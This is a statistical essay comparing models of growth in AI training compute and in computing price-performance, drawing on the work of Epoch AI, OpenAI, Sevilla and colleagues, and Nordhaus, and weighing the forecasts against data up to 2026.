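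The number of models in the running top group matters far less. For every size from five to 20, the simple exponential gave growth of between 5.15x and 5.44x per year, and the discontinuous exponential had the lower BIC in all the bootstrap samples. In a later analysis, Epoch AI found similar stability for the top five, ten and 15, and for start dates from 2017 to 2019. The findings therefore don't depend on using the top ten. But the samples overlap heavily, since every top-five model is also in the top ten, so the results don't independently confirm the slowdown.

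The growth rate for language models is nearly twice that of frontier models because language models started small. Epoch AI began this series in June 2017, when the transformer appeared, because it had only 21 earlier estimates. For notable language models, the simple exponential had the lowest BIC, at 682.7, about ten lower than each of the other curves. A flexible curve can give very imprecise estimates when the data are noisy. The best fit of the discontinuous exponential put a break in November 2022 and growth after it at 71x per year, which would mean doubling every two months, but the interval for that growth rate ran from 3.9x to almost 10,000x.

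Among the ten largest language models, there are signs of a slowdown around mid-2020, about when GPT-3 came out. The simple exponential gives growth of 10.0x per year, with a BIC of 151.2. The kinked exponential gives 5.0x per year since the break, with a BIC of 136.3, and the discontinuous exponential gives 6.7x, with a BIC of 135.7. The last two BICs are nearly equal, with odds of 1.3 to 1, but the corresponding projections for growth over five years are about 3,100x and 13,000x.

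Epoch AI's explanation is that language models grew quickly until they caught up with the largest models of any kind, and then grew with the frontier. This is more convincing than most explanations of breaks, because a group that grows faster than the frontier must eventually slow down or become the frontier. Either way, 9.5x per year is a poor guide to later growth.

Small details in how curves are compared can change the result. Using data from January 2025, Epoch AI found no break in the compute trend for large language models developed outside China since 2018, and growth of 4.8x per year. Reducing the minimum number of models per segment from ten to five produced a break in late 2019, with growth of 4.4x per year after it. Epoch had also decided to choose between two curves by cross-validation if their BICs differed by less than 2, and to take the curve with fewer parameters if their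 cross-validation errors were within 5% of each other. For Chinese models, these rules gave growth of 2.9x per year since late 2021. Choosing the lowest BIC instead gave 3.5x, which shortened the estimated time for Chinese models to reach the current level of models developed elsewhere from two years to about one and a half.

### How many independent models there are

The odds of 35,000 to 1 assume that each frontier model is independent evidence, but running top-ten models are not independent. A model enters the sample only if it is larger than the tenth-largest model so far, so earlier models determine which later ones count. An unusually large model stays in the top ten, and affects which later models qualify, until ten larger ones have appeared. Shared budgets and chip supplies add to the dependence.

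Very large odds can depend on the assumption that the models are independent. The sample without AlphaGo seems to contain about 96 models, judging from the BIC scores and p-values, and the LR for the kink is about 35. If the 96 models held only as much information as 48 independent ones, the LR would be about 17 and the odds of a slowdown would fall to about 17 to 1, from 35,000 to 1. If they held only as much as 32 independent ones, the odds would be below 2 to 1. Nobody has measured how many independent models the sample is equivalent to, and the number could well be close to 96. The bootstrap doesn't help, because it also assumes independence.

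### What data since 2010 can say about a hyperbola

The hyperbola fit frontier models worst, with a BIC 37 higher than the simple exponential's. Part of that gap must come from the fitting procedure. A hyperbola can come arbitrarily close to a simple exponential, so the BIC of the best-fitting one should never be much more than about 4.5 higher, the penalty for one extra parameter. The procedure presumably stopped at a curve that still bent upwards. Because frontier growth has slowed since 2010 and a hyperbola can only describe growth that speeds up, even a better fit would have a BIC far above the 195 and 201 of the curves with a break, though it would be about 244 at most.

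The hyperbola is still a serious candidate for notable models, even though the odds are 4 to 1 against it. Someone with good reason to expect feedback between compute and further investment might start at 4 to 1 in its favour and end up undecided.

The case for a hyperbola in training compute rests mainly on how much slower growth was before 2010, but Epoch AI's comparison leaves those years out. Its data can still count against a hyperbola that reaches infinity soon, such as in 2029, the rough estimate. A hyperbola that reaches infinity many decades from now would be almost straight on a log scale over the 14 years the data cover, so the data could not distinguish it from a simple exponential.

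A fair test would fit a hyperbola and a kinked exponential to all the models since the 1950s. Epoch AI left that test for later work, and its result would probably depend on a few rough early estimates.

### Better fit, worse forecast

Even a break that really happened may not be worth including in a forecast. Leaving it out biases the growth rate towards the old trend. Including it means estimating the current rate from the later data alone, which makes the estimate noisier. Boot and Pick (2019), in *Does modeling a structural break improve forecast accuracy?*, express the trade-off as a ratio:

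ζ = squared bias from using all the data / extra variance from using only the later data.

When ζ is at most 1, forecasts that use all the data are at least as accurate as those that use only the data after the break. A test for whether a break matters to a forecast therefore needs a higher threshold than a test for whether it exists. For a break at a known date, the 5% threshold rises from 3.84 to 7.00. When the date is unknown, the later data are even less reliable because the analyst may have misdated the break.

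Boot and Pick applied their test to a large collection of macroeconomic and financial series. Breaks that mattered for forecasting were two to three times rarer than the breaks Andrews's test detected, and forecasts that included only those that mattered were substantially more accurate. Bauwens, Koop and colleagues (2011) compared several ways of forecasting with breaks on 60 macroeconomic series and found that modelling the breaks often helped, but no single model was consistently best. Economic series differ from a list of AI models, but the trade-off between bias and noise is the same.

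Epoch AI's intervals allow a rough version of this calculation. For frontier models, excluding AlphaGo, the growth rate is 5.3x per year over all the data and 4.2x per year after the break, a difference of 0.10 OOMs per year. The standard error of the later rate is about 0.04, and ζ is about nine. It would still be well above 1 if the frontier models held only half as much independent information. If the break is real, the later rate is therefore the better one for forecasting.

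For notable models, the difference between the two rates is slightly larger, but the later rate is so uncertain that ζ is far below 1. Even if growth in notable models did speed up at the end of 2018, a forecaster would do better to ignore the break and use 4.1x.

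## How the choice of period changed the estimate for training compute

Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez based OpenAI's doubling time of 3.4 months on 15 systems from 2012 to the end of 2017. They chose systems that were fairly well known, had used a lot of compute for their time and had enough published detail for an estimate. Their line therefore shows the trend for compute-heavy systems and leaves out some important systems that needed little compute. The model in the transformer paper of June 2017 took only 0.089 petaflop/s-days to train. AlphaGo Zero, published four months later, took nearly 20,000 times as much.

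Later analysts kept OpenAI's methods for estimating compute but changed the period and the sample. The estimated doubling time rose from 3.4 months to more than two years, then fell to about six months.

### The record stalls after 2017

In 2021 Alex Lyzhov added seven later systems to OpenAI's chart. The compute of the largest training run had doubled about ten times in the three years before 2018, but less than once between 2018 and 2021. Describing Lyzhov's work, Sevilla and colleagues note that GPT-3, the largest model of 2020, needed 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero had in 2017. At that pace the compute of the largest run would double every 4.4 years.

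The exact ratio depends on whose estimates are used. Lohn and Musser (2022) put GPT-3's training compute at about 600,000 times AlexNet's, and OpenAI had put AlphaGo Zero's at 300,000 times AlexNet's. On these figures, the record doubled once in 31 months, which is still about nine times slower than OpenAI's trend.

Moving the endpoint also changes the long-run doubling time. Compute doubled every 3.4 months between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero, but every 4.8 months between AlexNet and GPT-3 (19.2 doublings in 92 months).

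Lyzhov was right about the record, but the record is weak evidence about training compute in general. After one exceptionally large run, it stays flat until other developers catch up, however fast their compute is growing. Sevilla and colleagues found that training compute doubled every 4.5 months across 62 models from December 2017 to February 2022, a period that includes most of the stall.

### Two steep pieces and a flatter whole

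Sevilla and colleagues collected 123 systems, about eight times as many as OpenAI had, and divided the history from 1952 to 2022 into three eras. In the Deep Learning Era, which began in 2010, the compute of ordinary models doubled every 5.7 months, compared with every 21.3 months before. The Large-Scale Era began in late 2015 with a group of much larger models, whose compute doubled every 9.9 months.

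To find out why their result for recent years differed from OpenAI's, they refitted the trend in their data over OpenAI's period, from AlexNet in September 2012 to AlphaZero in December 2017. They got a doubling time of 3.7 months, close to OpenAI's 3.4, so the larger dataset reproduces the fast trend when the period is the same.

The fit to all 93 models gives a doubling time of 5.7 months. This is hard to reconcile with the doubling times of 3.7 months up to December 2017 and 4.5 months after it, which might suggest about four months for the two periods together.

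This can happen because the two fitted lines do not meet. The line for the earlier period rises from 10¹⁶ to 10²¹ FLOP. The line for the later period starts 20 times lower, at 5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, and rises to 10²³. Because of this drop, a single line fitted to all the data is flatter than either of the two.

The slope of a single regression line splits exactly into three parts:

b = w₁b₁ + w₂b₂ + w₃b₃.

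Here b₁ and b₂ are the slopes within the two periods, and b₃ is the slope of the line joining their average points, (t̄₁, ȳ₁) and (t̄₂, ȳ₂). The weights add up to one. Each period's weight is proportional to its own Σ(t − t̄)², and the weight on b₃ is proportional to

n₁n₂(t̄₂ − t̄₁)²/(n₁ + n₂).

If the models were evenly spaced within each period, b₃, the slope between the two periods' average points, would get 74% of the weight. Those points would be at about 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP in spring 2015 and 2 × 10²¹ FLOP in January 2020, which is growth of about 700x in 4.7 years, or a doubling every 6.0 months. Combining the three weighted slopes gives a doubling time of 5.3 months. The published figure is 5.7 months, and the difference presumably comes from uneven dates and rounding in the published values. Most of the long-run slope therefore depends on the growth between the two average points, which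 neither of the shorter fits measures.

All three samples that Sevilla and colleagues fitted have this pattern. The figures for large-scale models in the next table start in September 2015.

| Models | Doubling time to December 2017 (months) | Doubling time from December 2017 (months) | Whole period (months) | Drop between the lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 3.7 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 20x |
| Regular-scale | 4.5 | 4.2 | 5.7 | 5x |
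| Large-scale | 3.0 | 8.7 | 10.7 | 30x |

The typical model's training compute probably did not fall 20-fold at the end of 2017. The gap more likely arises because the two short fits are imprecise. The 95% interval for the doubling time is 2.8 to 6.2 months in the earlier period and 3.3 to 7.1 months in the later one, and both include the long-run estimate of 5.7 months. The earlier interval also includes OpenAI's estimate of 3.4 months, so even the data from OpenAI's own period hardly distinguish the two estimates.

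A change in the sample may have contributed. The dataset has about twice as many models after December 2017 as before it, although the later period is a year shorter. Sevilla and colleagues applied their selection criteria more subjectively to models from 2020 onwards, because citations take time to accumulate. They also point out that papers with few citations, which tend to describe cheaper experiments, are easier to find when they are recent. If more small models got into the later sample, they would have lowered the line fitted to it.

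### One trend that slowed, or two trends

Sevilla and colleagues interpret these numbers in two ways. Either there was a single trend, whose doubling time rose from 3.7 to 4.5 months after 2017, or a separate trend of large-scale models began in late 2015. If there were two trends, OpenAI fitted one line to models from both. The early systems in its data were ordinary and several of the late ones were large-scale, so its line was steeper than the trend in ordinary models.

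They favour two trends because a single trend had failed to predict what happened after 2017, and because the large models seemed to come from companies that had suddenly become willing to spend far more. They also say that either using the longer period or separating out the large models would be enough to explain why their estimate differs from OpenAI's.

Their own figures suggest that the choice of period explains more of the difference than the separation of large-scale models does. Over OpenAI's period, removing the large-scale models lengthens the doubling time from 3.7 months to 4.5, less than half of the increase to 5.7. Extending the period to 2022 accounts for the whole increase, whether or not the large-scale models are included. Separating out those models also leaves a fivefold drop between the two trend lines for regular-scale models, so it explains only part of the break.

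The large-scale group is doubtful for another reason. It consists of models whose compute was far above the average for their time, and a moving threshold would pick out such a group from any widely scattered data, even if nothing special had happened in 2015. When Sevilla and colleagues lowered the threshold, the group grew from 20 models to 32 and its doubling time only changed from 10.3 months to 11.6. The estimate therefore doesn't seem to depend much on the exact threshold, but it could be just as stable if these models were only the largest ones in a single trend.

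The slower growth of the large models is better evidence that they were different, since the largest models in a steady trend should grow about as fast as the rest. Sevilla and colleagues suggest several possible causes for the slower growth: the chip shortage of 2020 to 2022, the difficulty of training one model across many processors, limited budgets, and large models that companies never disclosed. They also say it might be noise.

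Later models make it possible to test the large-scale trend. The fitted line ended at 8 × 10²³ FLOP in February 2022. With a doubling time of 9.9 months, it would have reached about 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP by July 2025, when xAI released Grok 4. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 35 times more. Some of the gap exists because Grok 4 was the largest known run, not a typical large model, but that alone can't explain a factor of 35. Either growth in the largest models' training compute sped up again after 2022, or it had never been as slow as the fitted rate.

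### AlphaGo at the end and at the start

Much of the apparent slowness comes from two systems that DeepMind published in 2017, AlphaGo Master in January and AlphaGo Zero in October. Such outliers can make a fitted line steeper or flatter, depending on which end of the period they are near.

Suppose that 13 models are evenly spaced over five years and lie exactly on a trend line with compute doubling every six months. Adding two models with 100 times as much compute as the line predicts makes 15, the size of OpenAI's dataset.

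| Position of the two outliers | Fitted doubling time (months) |
|---|---|
| End of the period | 4.5 |
| Middle | 6.0 |
| Start | 9.1 |

The trend in the other 13 models is the same in all three rows. OpenAI's period ended just after the two AlphaGo systems, so they made its fitted line steeper. They fall near the start of the Large-Scale Era, where they make the line flatter. These two systems alone could produce a good part of the sharp slowdown between the two fits.

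Sevilla and colleagues tested this on record-setting models, those that used more compute than every model before them. With AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero included, compute doubled every 8.5 months from 2016 to 2022. (In the text they give a doubling time of a year, but the 8.5 months in their table agrees better with the start and end of the fitted line.) Without those two models, it doubled every 7.5 months, about the same as the 7.2 months for record-setting models from 2009 to 2016. Excluding them also raised R² from 0.66 to 0.93.

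Removing the two AlphaGo systems also raised the number of records from seven to nine, because four later, smaller models now counted as records. A single outlier in a series of records therefore distorts the fitted line and also keeps later, smaller models out of the series. Before the removal, with only seven records, the 95% interval for the doubling time ran from 2.3 to 19.3 months.

There is a fair case for treating the two AlphaGo systems as exceptions. Sevilla and colleagues found no consistent trend among systems that play games, and the interval for those systems included falling compute. AlphaGo Zero's estimated cost was also more than seven times the $4.6 million estimated for GPT-3 nearly three years later. But an analyst who leaves out the two systems because they do not fit the trend line is choosing the data to suit the curve. It is safer to report the fits with and without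 them, and to be suspicious of any period that starts or ends in 2017.

### What 3.4 months implied for costs

Lohn and Musser calculated what training would cost if OpenAI's trend continued. At the advertised speed of Google's TPU v3 chips, one petaflop/s-day took about 57 hours and $450 of rented computing. GPT-3, at about 3,600 petaflop/s-days, would have cost around $1.65 million at that price. They deliberately kept the estimate low by assuming that the chips always ran at full speed.

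By GPT-3's release, the trend line had reached 20,000 petaflop/s-days, more than five times what GPT-3 used. By the end of 2021 it had reached just over a million, which would have cost more than $450 million. In October 2022 the projected cost of the largest model passed the $3.5 billion spent on the National Ignition Facility, a fusion laboratory. In May 2023 it passed the $13 billion cost of the search for the Higgs boson, and in June 2026 it passed the total output of the US economy.

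Cheaper computing would have made little difference to the date, because a shorter doubling time for training compute outweighs almost any plausible improvement in price. If the compute that a dollar buys doubled every four years, the date moved to November 2026, and if it doubled every two years, to May 2027.

Changing the doubling time matters far more. The last two rows of the next table start from GPT-3's cost of $1.65 million instead of the trend line, and hold prices constant.

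| Starting point | Doubling time of compute (months) | Compute per dollar | Cost passes US output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trend line | 3.4 | constant | June 2026 |
| Trend line | 3.4 | doubles every four years | November 2026 |
| Trend line | 3.4 | doubles every two years | May 2027 |
| GPT-3 | 3.4 | constant | early 2027 |
| GPT-3 | 5.7 | constant | late 2031 |

Starting from the real model instead of the trend line delays the crossing by less than a year, while changing the doubling time from 3.4 months to 5.7 months delays it by almost five years.

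Lohn and Musser argued that the trend had to break within two or three years at the latest, and might already have broken. They did not expect anyone to spend the US national income on a model. They were right that growth at that rate could not last. Their trend line would have reached almost 5 × 10²⁹ FLOP by July 2025, nearly a thousand times the estimate for Grok 4.

But the calculation is poor evidence for their broader conclusion that developers would soon have to rely less on adding compute. They wrote that the 3.4-month trend had continued largely uninterrupted up to GPT-3, but GPT-3 was already well below the trend line, and the record for training compute had at most roughly doubled since 2017. The impossible costs came from projecting a growth rate that the largest models no longer followed. Compute kept growing with a doubling time about twice as long, which was affordable for years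 longer.

OpenAI wrote in 2018 that the largest runs used hardware worth a few million dollars while the world spent $1 trillion a year on hardware, so absolute limits were far away. But going from $5 million to $1 trillion takes 17.6 doublings, which would take only five years at 3.4 months each and constant prices.

### The estimate in 2026

Epoch AI currently estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about 5x per year since 2020 (90% interval 4x to 6x), which is a doubling time of 5.2 months (4.6 to 6.0). The estimate did not change when Epoch AI updated its dashboard on 5 November 2026. In 2024, after comparing several curves and samples, it had recommended 4x to 5x per year as the summary of recent growth and the baseline for forecasts.

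This is close to the 5.7 months that Sevilla and colleagues found for 2012 to 2022, and well above OpenAI's 3.4 months. The agreement is encouraging, though the samples differ. The newer figure covers only frontier language models, and its period starts too late to include the AlphaGo systems.

A rough check with two record-holders gives a slightly slower rate. From GPT-3 in May 2020 to Grok 4 in July 2025, compute grew about 1,600-fold in 61 months, which is a doubling every 5.8 months, or 4.2x per year.

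Grok 4 was still the largest known training run in Epoch AI's 2026 summary, more than a year after its release. If the largest run had kept growing 5x per year, it would have reached about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP by December 2026, ten times Grok 4's compute. If nobody had trained anything larger than Grok 4 by then, the doubling time since GPT-3 would be 7.4 months. Public data don't show which is closer to the truth, because the leading companies usually keep their training compute secret.

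On 4 December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that most of the Claude models the company had released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and some considerably less. The models below 10²⁶ FLOP included some that had advanced the frontier of capability. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese technology news report, McCandlish added that outsiders generally overestimate Anthropic's training compute, and that much of the recent progress came from better algorithms. Yet the first model that Epoch AI estimates to have passed 10²⁶ FLOP, xAI's Grok-3, came out in February 2025.

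At least one outside analyst had to revise an estimate. In the replies to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong post, Vladimir Nesov wrote that an earlier guess for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 models had been 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and roughly halved the amount of hardware assumed for it. To make the new figure fit Anthropic's prices, Nesov also changed assumptions about the models' size, the number format used in training, the amount of data per parameter and how efficiently the chips run. None of these is public, so several different combinations could match the same prices. Nesov also noted that "most" does not rule out Anthropic's largest models having used more than 10²⁶ FLOP.

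An error of this size would matter if it affected many recent models. Suppose a fit covers six years of evenly spaced models, and analysts have overestimated every model from the last two years by a factor of three. If δ is the overestimate in OOMs, f the affected fraction of the period and L its length in years, the slope is too high by

6δf(1 − f)/L = 6 × 0.48 × (1/3) × (2/3)/6 ≈ 0.11 OOMs per year.

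A fitted rate of 5x per year would then mean a true rate of 3.9x, just below Epoch AI's 90% interval, and a doubling time of 6.1 months instead of 5.2.

The disclosure is not enough to justify that correction. It concerns one company, which considers itself more efficient than its competitors and gave only a ceiling for most of its models, not what each one used. Because Epoch AI defines the frontier by compute, a smaller estimate could also remove a Claude model from the frontier sample instead of lowering its position on the chart. The trend in the largest runs might then hardly change, even though the chart would omit some of the most capable models.

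Secrecy can also bias the slope downwards. If companies have trained models much larger than Grok 4 without publishing enough for an estimate, the recent end of the line is too low. Overestimated models and missing ones bias the slope in opposite directions, and nobody outside the companies can measure either effect. The 4x to 6x interval is therefore best read as the uncertainty among models with usable estimates, and the last two years of the series should be given less weight than their number of data points would suggest.

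## A century of computing prices

Records of price-performance, or speed per dollar, go back to mechanical calculators, much further than those of training compute, so they are the best available test of superexponential curves. On a log scale, the trend clearly bends upwards. Analysts disagree about whether it is still bending, and in 2023 their forecasts for 2030 differed by a factor of a hundred as a result.

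### The long record

The best-known chart of these prices is in Ray Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). It shows calculations per second per $1,000 for machines built since 1900, with a band that curves upwards through the points. The data behind it are hard to check. *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology*, a post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reports a failed search for the sources of a later version of the chart. The post also says it was unclear whether Kurzweil had adjusted prices for inflation.

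The economist William Nordhaus documented the same history more carefully in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007). He collected data on 253 devices from 1850 to 2006, starting with clerks adding columns by hand and ending with Dell PCs. He measured speed by addition time for the early machines and by performance on suites of programs for the late ones. The inflation-adjusted cost of a computation fell by a factor of about seven trillion.

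Nearly all of that fall came after the Second World War. When Nordhaus searched for a single break, 1944 fit best, although neighbouring years fit about as well. He then fitted a line whose slope could change in 1945 and every ten years after that. The rates in the table are continuous.

| Period | Fall in cost per year (continuous rate) | Doubling time (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1945 | 0.6% | more than 100 |
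| 1945–1955 | 45.1% | 1.5 |
| 1955–1965 | 42.5% | 1.6 |
| 1965–1975 | 36.3% | 1.9 |
| 1975–1985 | 21.6% | 3.2 |
| 1985–1995 | 74.3% | 0.93 |
| 1995–2006 | 60.8% | 1.1 |

The first rate has a standard error of 1.0 percentage point, so it could be zero. The early data are also poor. Nordhaus considered the price and performance figures reasonably reliable for only 12 of 32 technologies from before 1940, and estimates of a machine's speed could differ by a factor of three. But errors of that size can't explain a jump from almost no progress to a doubling every year and a half.

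After 1945, the doubling time got longer for forty years and then dropped sharply, a pattern that a smooth superexponential curve can't produce. Some of the variation is noise, since the only clearly significant change of slope after 1945 is the one in 1985, but there is no sign of steady acceleration.

In *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* (2011), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues formally tested the shape of the curve on six series covering data storage, bandwidth and computing speed. Three series were measured per dollar, and five began in the nineteenth century. They kept only the record-setting technologies and allowed for errors that persisted from one date to the next. A simple exponential failed the test for all six series.

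Nagy and colleagues could not say which curve should replace it. A kinked exponential had a lower BIC than a hyperbola for five of the six series, and a double exponential had a higher BIC than the hyperbola for four, but the differences were too small to be decisive. The dates at which the hyperbolas became infinite were too uncertain to mean much. They expected the kinked curve to forecast poorly, because if growth has changed speed once, it may do so again. They also warned that all their fits described the past and might not predict the future.

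A long flat stretch followed by a long steep one is enough to reject a single straight line, so rejecting the line is only weak evidence about whether growth is still speeding up.

### Slower estimates for recent decades

By the 2010s, several analysts were finding much slower progress. AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasting, compared the years after 2011 with the previous 25 and concluded only that progress "tentatively looks slower than usual" (Grace, 2017). It was cautious partly because the data mixed different measures of performance. *Twenty-first century progress in computing* (Coyle and Hampton, 2023) allowed for new types of chip and for cloud computing, and also found a slowdown, starting in the mid-2010s.

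Epoch AI has made several estimates for AI hardware. *Trends in GPU price-performance* (2022) covered GPUs of all kinds. *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30% Each Year* (Rahman, 2024) covered leading data-centre GPUs and included the cost of the servers that hold them. The newest estimate is the spending-weighted average for all AI chips sold.

| Estimate | Data | Period | Doubling time (years) |
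|---|---|---|---|
| Nordhaus | Computers of all kinds | 1945–1980 | 1.9 |
| Nordhaus | Computers of all kinds | 1980–2006 | 1.1 |
| AI Impacts | Long-run computing costs | Quarter-century before 2017 | 1.2 |
| AI Impacts | Cheapest available hardware | 2011–2017 | 3.0–4.8 |
| Epoch AI | 470 GPUs, 32-bit operations | 2006–2021 | 2.5 |
| Rahman | Leading data-centre GPUs with servers | Up to 2024 | 2.6 |
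| Epoch AI | 24 AI chips, weighted by spending | 2023–2025 | 1.7 |

These studies measure different things, and the number format they choose is especially important. Chips can handle 16-bit or 8-bit numbers faster than 32-bit ones, and AI developers have moved to the shorter formats. *Trends in GPU price-performance* (2022) counted only 32-bit operations, and one of its authors later called it accurate but possibly misleading for that reason.

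### The case for the long curve

*Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance*, a 2023 post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the slower estimates are a poor guide to the future. The argument has five steps:

1. Each computing technology follows an S-curve. It improves slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again.
2. A study of recent years sees only one technology, the GPU, and so finds a doubling time of two to three years.
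3. Kurzweil's chart spans many technologies, and the trend still holds. The newest point is a consumer graphics card, the AMD RX 7600, which performs 21.4 trillion operations per second and cost $269.99.
4. The curve through the chart is a double exponential. Its instantaneous doubling time was 0.93 years in 2023 and keeps falling.
5. By 2030, price-performance should therefore improve roughly 1000x, whereas an ordinary exponential gives 10x.

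The author accepted that the trend might end in 2023, but did not want to predict its end after it had held for 123 years.

The S-curve premise is reasonable, and Nordhaus's rates are roughly consistent with it. Progress was slow in the first full decade of the microprocessor, fast in the second and a little slower after that. But a series of S-curves can add up to any long-run trend, so the acceleration in step 4 has to be shown from the data. In *Moore's Law over 125 years* (2023), for example, the investor Steve Jurvetson uses the same premise to argue that computing follows a pure exponential.

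The arithmetic in step 5 also goes too far. A 1000-fold improvement is ten doublings, and fitting ten into seven years takes an average doubling time of 0.7 years. A constant doubling time of 0.93 years gives

2^(7/0.93) ≈ 180x.

Further acceleration would raise the forecast, but the long record limits how fast the doubling time can fall. If the growth rate is now r and rises at a rate c, the total past growth of ln C is at most r/c. A doubling time of 0.93 years means that r = 0.745. The seven-trillion-fold improvement that Nordhaus measured is 29.6 on the natural log scale, so c can't be more than 0.745/29.6 = 0.025 per year. Growth over the next seven years is then at most

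(r/c)(e^(7c) − 1) = 5.7,

or about 300x. Any double exponential that reached 1000x would be too flat in the past to match the history that is supposed to justify it.

### Objections and replies

Several commenters on LessWrong raised objections. When one asked how the curve could give 1000x, the author said that the equation was "simply an eyeballed curve fit to Kurzweil's own curve" and that the 1000x was a rough reading of the chart. The author guessed that the improvement would be at least 100x.

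The same commenter asked for a backtest, but the author's reply did not include one. The author had claimed in the post that, at any time in the past century, exponential forecasts over a decade would have been consistently wrong, by a growing margin. Nordhaus's rates allow a rough check of this claim. A forecaster who extended the previous decade's rate would have been far too pessimistic in 1945 and 1985, slightly too optimistic in 1955, and more clearly too optimistic in 1965, 1975 and 1995.

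Another commenter objected that the post mixed different kinds of operations. The author had added a table of five price-performance figures, in which the H100 scores twice as well at 8 bits as at 16. That difference equals almost a year of growth on the long curve. The table also lists the RX 7600's speed as 8-bit, though the post itself describes it as single-precision (32-bit). The commenter added that the H100 figures seemed to assume a mode that skips some calculations. For another Nvidia card, the RTX 4090, the commenter said the table used a general-purpose speed, although the card's specialised 8-bit units are eight times as fast. The author accepted a correction about the H100 but defended comparing 8-bit integer and 8-bit floating-point speeds.

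One objection was about physical limits. Transistors can't be smaller than atoms, and stacking them in layers helps less than it might because most would have to stay off at any given time. Erasing a bit of information also takes a minimum amount of energy. The author replied that the argument was mainly economic, since the price of a chip can fall even if its speed doesn't rise.

This reply has some merit, but lower selling prices can't sustain much growth in price-performance. One commenter cited reports that Nvidia's margins were 80–90% of the sale price and suggested that ordinary competition would improve price-performance about tenfold. Another checked the accounts and found that Nvidia had revenue of $61 billion and direct costs of $17 billion in the year to January 2024, so selling everything at cost would have cut prices by a factor of 3.6. AMD, which made the card in the post, had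 almost no operating profit to give up. In any case, removing a margin raises price-performance once and doesn't change its later growth rate.

The most damaging objection came from an AI researcher who used to design chips. The researcher used Wikipedia's list of the cheapest computing available at different times to measure how long each 100-fold improvement had taken, ending with the same AMD card as the post.

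| Period | Time for 100x (years) | Doubling time (years) |
|---|---|---|
| 1997–2003 | 6 | 0.9 |
| 2003–2012 | 9 | 1.4 |
| 2012–2023 | 11 | 1.7 |

These are only four data points, and they have the same problems with number formats as the other figures in the debate. Still, the post's own final data point comes from a series whose doubling time had been lengthening for twenty years. A doubling time of 0.93 years described the late 1980s and the 1990s well, but it was out of date by 2023.

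### The forecasts in 2026

Both forecasts run to 2030, and data are already available for part of that period. Epoch AI estimates that a dollar spent on AI chips bought 5.6 × 10¹¹ bit-operations per second in the first quarter of 2023 and 1.4 × 10¹² in the last quarter of 2025, in constant dollars. That is a 2.5-fold improvement in two and three-quarter years. The fitted growth rate is 49% a year (90% interval 36% to 66%), and Epoch AI still gave that figure when it updated its dashboard in November 2026.

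The prices for Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips are what customers pay, including the seller's margin. The prices for Google and Amazon chips are close to what those companies pay their manufacturing partners, so these chips look like better value than they would to an outside buyer. Google's TPU v6e has 5.9 times the performance per dollar of an H100 at its 2025 price, while Nvidia's GB300 has 2.3 times.

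The precision isn't strictly fixed either. Epoch AI multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each operation, so running twice as fast on numbers half as long doesn't raise a chip's adjusted speed. But a chip that is unusually fast in one format can still rate higher. Epoch AI's sales data list Nvidia's B300 at the same 8-bit speed as the B200, but at a price of $43,000 instead of $37,000. The newer B300 still has about a third more bit-adjusted speed per dollar, presumably because of its speed at 4 bits.

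A stricter comparison uses only Nvidia's chips, at 8-bit precision and customer prices. Dividing capacity by cost in Epoch AI's sales data gives 34 H100-equivalents per million dollars in early 2023 and 60 in the third quarter of 2025. After inflation, capacity per dollar grew about 1.9x in those two and a half years. The growth is 2.1x with the higher 2023 H100 price from Epoch AI's price-performance series.

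| Forecast or measurement | After 2.5 years | After 2.75 years | After seven years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast of 10x | 2.3x | 2.5x | 10x |
| Constant doubling time of 0.93 years | 6.4x | 7.8x | 180x |
| Forecast of 1000x | 12x | 15x | 1000x |
| All AI chips, bit-adjusted | – | 2.5x | 16x at the fitted rate |
| Nvidia chips, 8-bit, margin included | 1.9x–2.1x | – | 6x–8x at the same rate |

So far the 10x forecast is almost exactly right, and the 1000x forecast is too high by a factor of about six. Even a constant doubling time of 0.93 years gives about three times the measured improvement. The starting date makes some difference, because prices barely improved in 2023. Between the last quarters of 2023 and 2025, the bit-adjusted measure rose 2.6x, compared with 1.9x under the 10x forecast and 7.2x under the 1000x forecast.

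The slower pace predates 2023. By Epoch AI's figures, the GB300 is about 37 times as cost-effective as Nvidia's P100 of 2016, which is a doubling every 1.7 years. Doubling every year would have made it about 500 times as cost-effective.

To reach 1000x by the end of 2030, price-performance would have to improve another 400-fold from its level at the end of 2025, doubling every seven months for five years. Price-performance did not improve nearly that fast in any decade of Nordhaus's record, though a new technology could still speed up progress before 2030.

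### When the long period should count for more

A forecaster can also use a long period without fitting an accelerating curve, by averaging the growth rate over the whole electronic era and assuming that it stays constant. The next table uses Nordhaus's figures to compare this method with extending the previous decade's rate. Each error is the ratio between the forecast and the actual price-performance ten years later.

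| Forecast made in | Previous decade's rate | Average rate since 1945 |
|---|---|---|
| 1965 | 1.9x too high | 2.1x too high |
| 1975 | 4.3x too high | 7.2x too high |
| 1985 | 190x too low | 44x too low |
| 1995 | 3.9x too high | 5.4x too low |

The recent rate does better in three cases out of four, but its one failure is very large. The sum of squared errors on a log scale is about a third lower for the long average. Four forecasts are a small sample, and the rates come from a fit to the whole series, which nobody had at the time. Still, the pattern makes sense, because recent data usually describe the next few years best but can't be used to predict when a technology will start improving much faster.

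The long average therefore deserves more weight when the forecast extends far enough for a new technology to take over, or when the recent data cover only one product cycle. Both conditions applied to some extent in 2023. Nordhaus's average rate since 1945 is 45% a year, which gives 23x over seven years and 3.4x by the end of 2025. A forecast at that rate would have been too high so far, but by much less than the 1000x forecast.

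Extending an accelerating curve requires stronger evidence, because the forecaster has to show that the doubling time kept falling up to the date of the forecast. In computing prices, most of the upward bend comes from the switch to electronic machines in the 1940s. Doubling times have both risen and fallen since then, and in 2023 they were longer than in the 1990s.

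## AI chip sales since 2022

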